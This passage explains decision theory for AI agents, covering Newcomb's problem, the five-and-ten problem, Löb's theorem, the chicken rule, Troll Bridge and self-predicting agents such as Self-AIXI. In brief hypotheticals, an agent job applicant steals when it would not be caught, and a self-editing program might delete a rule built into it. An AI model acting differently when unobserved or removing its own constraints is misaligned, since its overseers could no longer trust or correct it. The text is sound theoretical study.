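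These results apply to learners that estimate the value of acts. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that estimate the value of whole policies. Those learners generally end up with the policy that EDT would rank highest among those they consider. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also compares policies. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be incomplete. Where the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several possible environments, it judges each policy by how well that policy would do in the worst of them.

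They tested the agent on a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If it takes one box with probability q and the predictor's accuracy is R, its average reward is

10[q(2R − 1) + 1 − R] + (1 − q)

The average reward rises with q when R is above 0.55, EDT's threshold for prizes in this ratio, and falls with q when R is below it. The agent took one box when R was above 0.55 and two when it was below, which maximizes its average reward. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policies in Death in Damascus, including mixed ones.

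The agent did not have to learn any of this, because the programmers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It faced only one possible environment, so considering the worst case made no difference. Any agent that compared the average rewards of policies would have made the same choice. The experiments in which the agent did have to learn about its environment contained no predictor.

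## Programs that prove things about their own choices

A learning agent finds out what reward an act brings by trying it. A program that has its own source code and a complete description of its surroundings could instead prove what reward each act would bring. Yudkowsky's planner labels its actions "reachable" before it starts searching and never checks whether it will take them. A program that can prove things about itself may discover whether it will take an action, which in effect makes it its own predictor. This can lead it to make absurd choices even when nobody else is predicting what it will do.

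### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, a program can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple program that faces this choice. It has its own code and the code of its world, which pays $5 if it takes the five and $10 if it takes the ten. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form

(if I take the five, I get x) and (if I take the ten, I get y)

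where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the five. If it finds none before its time runs out, it takes the ten.

One would expect it to find no such proof, since the ten is worth more. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes the five. Let P be the sentence "if the program takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing". The argument then runs as follows:

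1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The program will find this proof, or another that favours the five, and take the five.
3. The world pays $5 to a program that takes the five, so the first half of P is true.
4. Since the program takes the five, it doesn't take the ten. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The program can go through steps 1 to 4 itself, so it can prove this.
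6. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P.
7. It finds the proof and takes the five.

Löb's theorem applies to any formal system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. An article in Inference explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything they prove is true, so "if P has a proof, then P is true" holds for every sentence P. Yet the system can prove this statement only when it can also prove P.

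The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose that the system proves "if P has a proof, then P is true", and add "P is false" to its axioms. The enlarged system can prove that the original one has no proof of P. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "P is false" leads to a contradiction only if the original system can prove P. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent, so the original system can prove P.

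Everything the program proves about the two notes is true. It won't take the ten, so in the logician's sense it is true that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing, and also true that if it takes the ten, it gets a million dollars. It is a mistake to treat either sentence as information about what would happen if the program took the ten. *Spurious Counterfactuals* uses the term in its title for unduly low evaluations of an act that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling.

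*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem. The paper's own example is an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and does whatever the proof shows to be best. A malicious supplier can make this agent choose badly by giving it a spurious proof, which passes the check because it is valid. Ana's friend had the same kind of power over her when he could choose among self-fulfilling forecasts.

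An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it won't take the ten, EDT's formula for the value of taking it divides zero by zero. Levi would say that taking the ten is then no longer an option, which may be the right way to use the word "option" but doesn't help a program that ought to take the ten.

### The order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their program needs a proof to take the five but takes the ten by default. A program that treated the two notes alike would look for any proof of what they pay and take the note shown to pay more. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten, since the straightforward proof is very short. But in a more complicated world with the same payoffs, the straightforward proof would be longer, while the spurious one would hardly lengthen because it bypasses the complications.

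*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to step 2. Even if P has a proof, an even-handed program might first find a proof that the ten pays more, and act on that. To rule this out, the program would have to prove that no contrary proof comes earlier in its search, which requires an assumption about its own consistency that it can't justify. The objection works against careless statements of the argument, but it doesn't affect the original program, which ignores proofs in favour of the ten. A commenter on the post replied that the difficulty isn't specific to one program, because any program that takes the ten has to evaluate the case where it takes the five, and it is unclear what it should assume about its own reasoning in that case.

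*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives the exact conditions under which an even-handed program fails. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT.) In this model, the program can use an oracle to check whether any given sentence has a proof. For each note, it tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. If it can prove that it won't take a note, it can prove any claim about what taking that note pays, so it records whichever payoff it tests first.

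Suppose the first payoff the program tests is $5 for taking the five and $0 for taking the ten. If it could prove that it won't take the ten, it would record those payoffs and take the five. Such a proof would therefore make its own conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists. If ties go to the ten, the program takes the five whenever the first payoff it tests for the ten is lower than both $5 and the first payoff it tests for the five. The program goes wrong because its proofs can use facts about its own search order, and it couldn't complete the argument with less information about itself.

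A little doubt about its own hardware wouldn't be enough to fix the agent's reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It can assign a sensible probability to going right, but it associates going right with being damaged, and so with the other harm that damage would cause. If the agent always goes left because of this association, it does so for a bad reason.

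### Taking any option one has ruled out

Vladimir Nesov's repair, which Benson-Tilsen describes, adds a step before the program evaluates payoffs. The program checks whether there is any option it can prove it won't take. If it finds one, it takes that option immediately. This is known as "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

If a program with this rule could prove that it won't take the ten, it would take the ten, and so it would have proved something false. If its axioms are sound, no such proof exists. This also rules out the spurious evaluation. From the description of the world, the program can prove that taking the ten pays $10. If it could also prove that taking the ten pays nothing, it could combine the two and prove that it won't take the ten, which it can't do. So $10 is the only payoff it can prove for the ten, and it takes the ten.

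If the program's axioms are sound, it never has to act on the rule, because the rule makes it impossible for the program to prove that it won't take a particular option. Kapitan and Levi both require that an agent has not already ruled out any of her options. People usually meet this condition without trying, while the program meets it because its programmer included the rule.

Benson-Tilsen proves that the simple programs in the model need a rule of this kind. A programmer who knows only which options and payoffs are possible can guarantee the best choice only with a search order that starts, for every option, with a payoff at least as high as any the program could get. An option that the program had ruled out would then appear to offer that payoff, so the program would choose it, as it would under the chicken rule.

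A drawback of the rule is that the program must not know what it is going to do, even though it has a full description of itself. Benson-Tilsen also doubts that the rule is reflectively consistent. A program that could edit its own code might delete the rule, and nobody has shown that it wouldn't. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any option whose probability is 0, but in one mathematical framework this may raise the probability only to an infinitesimal.

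There has been some progress on the wider question of when agents keep their way of deciding. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts that Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. It credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that agents that reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle, and it sketches positive results for several updateless agents. These results make it more plausible that some agents would keep their decision theory, but they don't show that an agent would keep a rule that exists only to hide its choice from itself.

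*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes a different repair, in which the agent sets aside some of what it knows about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, it forgets everything except that it takes the five with some probability p and the ten with probability 1 − p. Its average payoff is then

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

which is highest when p is 0, so it takes the ten. The post regards the chicken rule as a trick for acting as though one had forgotten these facts without really forgetting them.

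Forgetting seems a more natural way to deliberate than threatening to defy one's own proofs, but the agent has to know what to forget. Suppose someone who takes one box will next choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while someone who takes both will next choose between nothing and $10 million. An agent that forgets everything about how it decides can't tell what it would get from the second choice, so it can't evaluate the first. The post suggests that the agent compare policies that cover all the choices. This works here, but the post describes the method only informally and gives no general rule for what to forget.

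### Trying each option at random

The other way to keep options open by rule is to make the program occasionally choose at random. A program that faces the five-and-ten problem every day might toss a coin on 1% of days to decide which note to take. It would soon learn from experience that the ten pays more. The direct cost is small, since the program takes the five on only 0.5% of days and averages $9.975 a day instead of $10.

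The program must not be able to foresee when it will experiment. Otherwise it could treat experimental days as a separate kind of case and learn nothing from them about ordinary days. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a rule can prevent this by making the program take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. This rule is very close to the chicken rule, except that the program has to act on it from time to time.

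A more serious problem is that experiments show only what happens when the agent does something unexpectedly. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's code, and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if it could get away with it. If the agent steals only in a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing. The agent's experiments could then mislead it, as the self-driving car's did, by teaching it that stealing pays. If it made stealing its normal practice, the interviewer would foresee this and wouldn't hire it.

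### The troll under the bridge

Abram Demski's essay *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a troll who, unlike anyone in the examples so far, cares how a program keeps its options open. The program must choose whether to cross a bridge. If it crosses for a bad reason, the troll will blow up the bridge with the program on it. Otherwise the troll lets it pass. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and not crossing 0.

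In the simplest version, the bad reason is faulty logic. The program reasons in PA, and the troll blows up the bridge if the program crosses and PA is inconsistent. Hardly anyone doubts that PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. The program takes whichever option it can prove to be worth most, and stays if there is a tie. Let Q be the sentence "if the program crosses, it gets −10". The program then reasons as follows:

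1. Suppose that Q has a proof in PA and that the program crosses.
2. It crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing pays 10.
3. PA then proves both that crossing pays −10 and that crossing pays 10. These can't both be true of a program that crosses, so PA proves that the program doesn't cross.
4. PA can also verify that the program has found a proof in favour of crossing, and will therefore cross. So PA proves that it crosses and that it doesn't, which makes PA inconsistent.
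5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the program gets −10.
6. It follows that if Q has a proof, Q is true. All of this reasoning can take place within PA, so by Löb's theorem, PA proves Q.

The program now has a proof that crossing yields −10 and another that staying yields 0, so it stays. It is strange that the program is certain the bridge would blow up. Its failure to cross is unsurprising, because it acts only on what it can prove and could never have proved that the bridge was safe, since no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

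In the next version, the program can weigh risks. It assigns a probability to each act, and its probabilities are consistent with logic, so anything it can prove has probability 1. It follows a probabilistic chicken rule, which is meant to keep its options open. If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses, and if its probability of staying is 0, it stays. Otherwise, it takes the option with the higher expected value and stays if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the program crosses under the chicken rule, because its probability of crossing was 0.

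Suppose again that Q has a proof and that the program crosses. Because it is certain of Q, it values crossing at −10, below the 0 it would get by staying. Only the chicken rule could then have made it cross, so the troll blows up the bridge. So if Q has a proof, Q is true, and again by Löb's theorem, Q does have a proof. The program therefore values crossing at −10 and stays.

One would expect it to compare the risk with the reward. If it thought that the troll would blow up the bridge with probability r, crossing would be worth

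10(1 − r) − 10r = 10 − 20r

so it should cross if r is below one half. If being blown up cost only 0.000001, it should cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure of disaster. But the program stays even then, because it has proved that if it crosses, disaster is certain.

*Troll Bridge* extends the argument to agents that learn. The troll now also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses as a random experiment, since that isn't a good reason to cross either. Demski considers an agent that experiments at random and uses logical induction, a method for gradually assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. According to Demski, who leaves out the proof, this agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the argument above and never crosses again. A simple learner that does no logical reasoning can avoid this if it starts out optimistic about crossing,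 because it crosses, finds that it is safe, and keeps crossing.

### Is it a mistake not to cross?

One reader of *Troll Bridge* thinks that the program's reasoning looks sane when put into words. The program reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and must then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. It concludes that the bridge would blow up and that it should not cross. An engineer who knew the program's code and saw it step onto the bridge would also expect an explosion.

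Another reader replies that the engineer is right to draw this inference but the program would be wrong to. While deciding, the program should consider what crossing would cause, and crossing can't make arithmetic inconsistent. This repeats the dispute over the smoking lesion, with faulty logic in place of the lesion. Demski now considers the troll's bridge the better version of that problem.

Demski's own objection is about circularity. Suppose a chess player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She decides against it because she thinks only poor players put their queens in danger, and a poor player would bungle the next three moves. She is judging the move by what it suggests about her ability. In the discussion, Demski concedes that this can be sensible if she has independent evidence that such moves go badly for her. It is circular, and not sensible,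 if the move looks bad only because she expects to play badly after it, and she expects to play badly only because the move looks bad.

The version of the program that relies entirely on proof refuses to cross because it has no guarantee that the bridge is safe, as one would expect of a program that requires one. Its belief about what would happen if it crossed is odd, but it wouldn't have crossed without that belief either. The probabilistic version was supposed to be able to take a calculated risk, but it evaluates crossing wrongly, even though every step of its proof is valid. It gives up 10 to avoid a danger that it would consider remote if it hadn't found the proof, and the proof works only because the program would act on it.

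Some defenders of proof-based decision theories reply that the problem is unfair. In the probabilistic version, the troll responds to the program's reason for crossing, not to the crossing itself, so the case isn't decision-determined in Yudkowsky's sense. But that objection doesn't apply to the first version, where the payoff depends only on whether the program crosses and whether arithmetic is consistent. In that version, a program with the single instruction "cross" would get 10. Both programs stayed on their own side because of what they had proved, and the troll did nothing to either of them.

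How to avoid the mistake is less clear. Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common. One reader suggests that the program could stop reasoning before it reaches the damaging proof. Demski answers that the proof is short, so the program would have to stop very early, before its other conclusions had become reliable. Demski prefers an agent that learns the consequences of its actions by observing them. After enough safe crossings, it could expect the next one to be safe even if logic implied otherwise. The drawback is that its expectations may conflict with something it could prove.

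### Agents that learn to predict themselves

Another approach is to let the agent learn about itself the way it learns about everything else. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner. AIXI gives every computable environment it might be in a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the environment's shortest program, so simpler environments start out more probable. It updates these weights on what it observes and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. It also treats itself as separate from the environments it considers, so it has no reason to predict its own choices.

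Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own future choices. It learns from its past behaviour what it is likely to do, instead of searching through every possible plan. For each available act, it estimates the total reward it would get by doing that act now and then behaving as predicted, and it takes the act with the highest estimate. Similarly, a person might decide whether to join a gym by estimating how often she will really go. As Self-AIXI's choices improve, so does the behaviour it predicts. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, its behaviour approaches AIXI's.

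Self-AIXI therefore has option-credences and can still compare its options. But it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it can't infer from its own actions what a twin in another room is doing.

Two agents trying to predict each other face a further problem, since neither may be able to include the other among the possibilities it considers. In 2015, Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a mathematical device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number q. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below q. If the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random.

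This freedom to answer at random lets the oracle handle programs that defy its answers. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at that probability either answer is allowed. Answering at random smooths out the kind of jump that let Ana defy every forecast, and a fixed-point theorem again guarantees that a suitable set of answers exists, though no ordinary computer can produce them.

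*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) draws on both ideas. The agent it describes considers possible universes, each containing the agent itself, its environment and any other agents. The agent predicts its own actions and observations together and updates on both, so its actions can be evidence about the rest of the world. If it thinks another agent is built the same way, its own decision to cooperate makes it expect the other to cooperate too. It chooses as EDT recommends, and so cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma without having to see the copy's source code.

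Meulemans and colleagues prove their main results about behaviour by assuming that the agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that the actual universe is among those it considers possible. The agent's predictions then converge on the truth, even when other agents are also learning and changing. If several such agents play a game repeatedly, they end up close to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'. The idea draws on Spohn's earlier work on games in which the players' choices depend on each other.

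The assumption is demanding because an agent can't easily consider universes that contain agents as complex as itself. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a range of possible universes that satisfies the assumption and includes every computable universe. They also prove that an agent that favours simpler universes will always start out expecting some connection between its own policy and its environment, because one program can describe two similar agents more briefly than two unrelated ones.

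That connection may be weak. Suppose that it takes 100 bits to describe an agent and another 10 to add a copy of it. A universe with the agent and its copy then has a weight of 2^−110, while a universe with the agent and one particular different agent of the same length has a weight of 2^−200. But there could be almost 2^100 different agents of that length, and together they would outweigh the copy by about a thousand to one. In the twins' dilemma described earlier, with its prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, cooperation has the higher evidential value only if the probability of facing a copy is above 1 in 1,000. If partial likenesses don't count, the probability in this example is just below that, so the agent would need evidence about the other player before it cooperated.

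### What self-prediction leaves open

These theorems don't show that one-boxing is rational. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning suits an agent that is part of the world it predicts, but such an agent doesn't need to follow EDT to predict accurately. A causal agent could use the same predictions, correctly expect the opaque box to be empty, and still take both boxes. The theory also doesn't change what EDT recommends when the boxes are transparent.

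Even for an evidential agent, the convergence result covers only predictions of what actually happens. It does not cover what would have happened if the agent had taken the other option, which matters most in Newcomb's problem and which the agent never observes. An agent could keep taking the $5 note because it believed the $10 note was worthless, and every prediction it tested would come true.

Suppose that an agent has learned that it nearly always takes one box, and that the predictor has learned this too. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent has to ask what it would mean if it took both boxes this time. It might mean that its way of choosing had changed and that the predictor had foreseen this, in which case the opaque box is empty. Or it might be a slip that the predictor missed, in which case the box is full. Let t be the probability that it is a slip. Then

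V(one box) ≈ 1,000,000

V(both boxes) ≈ 1,000,000t + 1,000

The agent keeps taking one box as long as t is below 0.999. An agent that nearly always takes both boxes should switch to one-boxing under the same condition, because one-boxing would be worth about 1,000,000(1 − t) to it and two-boxing about 1,000.

The agent can learn little about t from its past choices because it has hardly ever departed from its habit. It could experiment at random, but if the predictor can't foresee the experiments, every departure will be a slip. The agent will find the box full when it experiments with two-boxing and empty when it experiments with one-boxing, so it will conclude that t is close to 1 and take both boxes. Random trials correct a program that has wrongly ruled out the $10 note, but they lead an evidential agent to choose as CDT recommends when the predictor responds to the agent's settled way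 of choosing.
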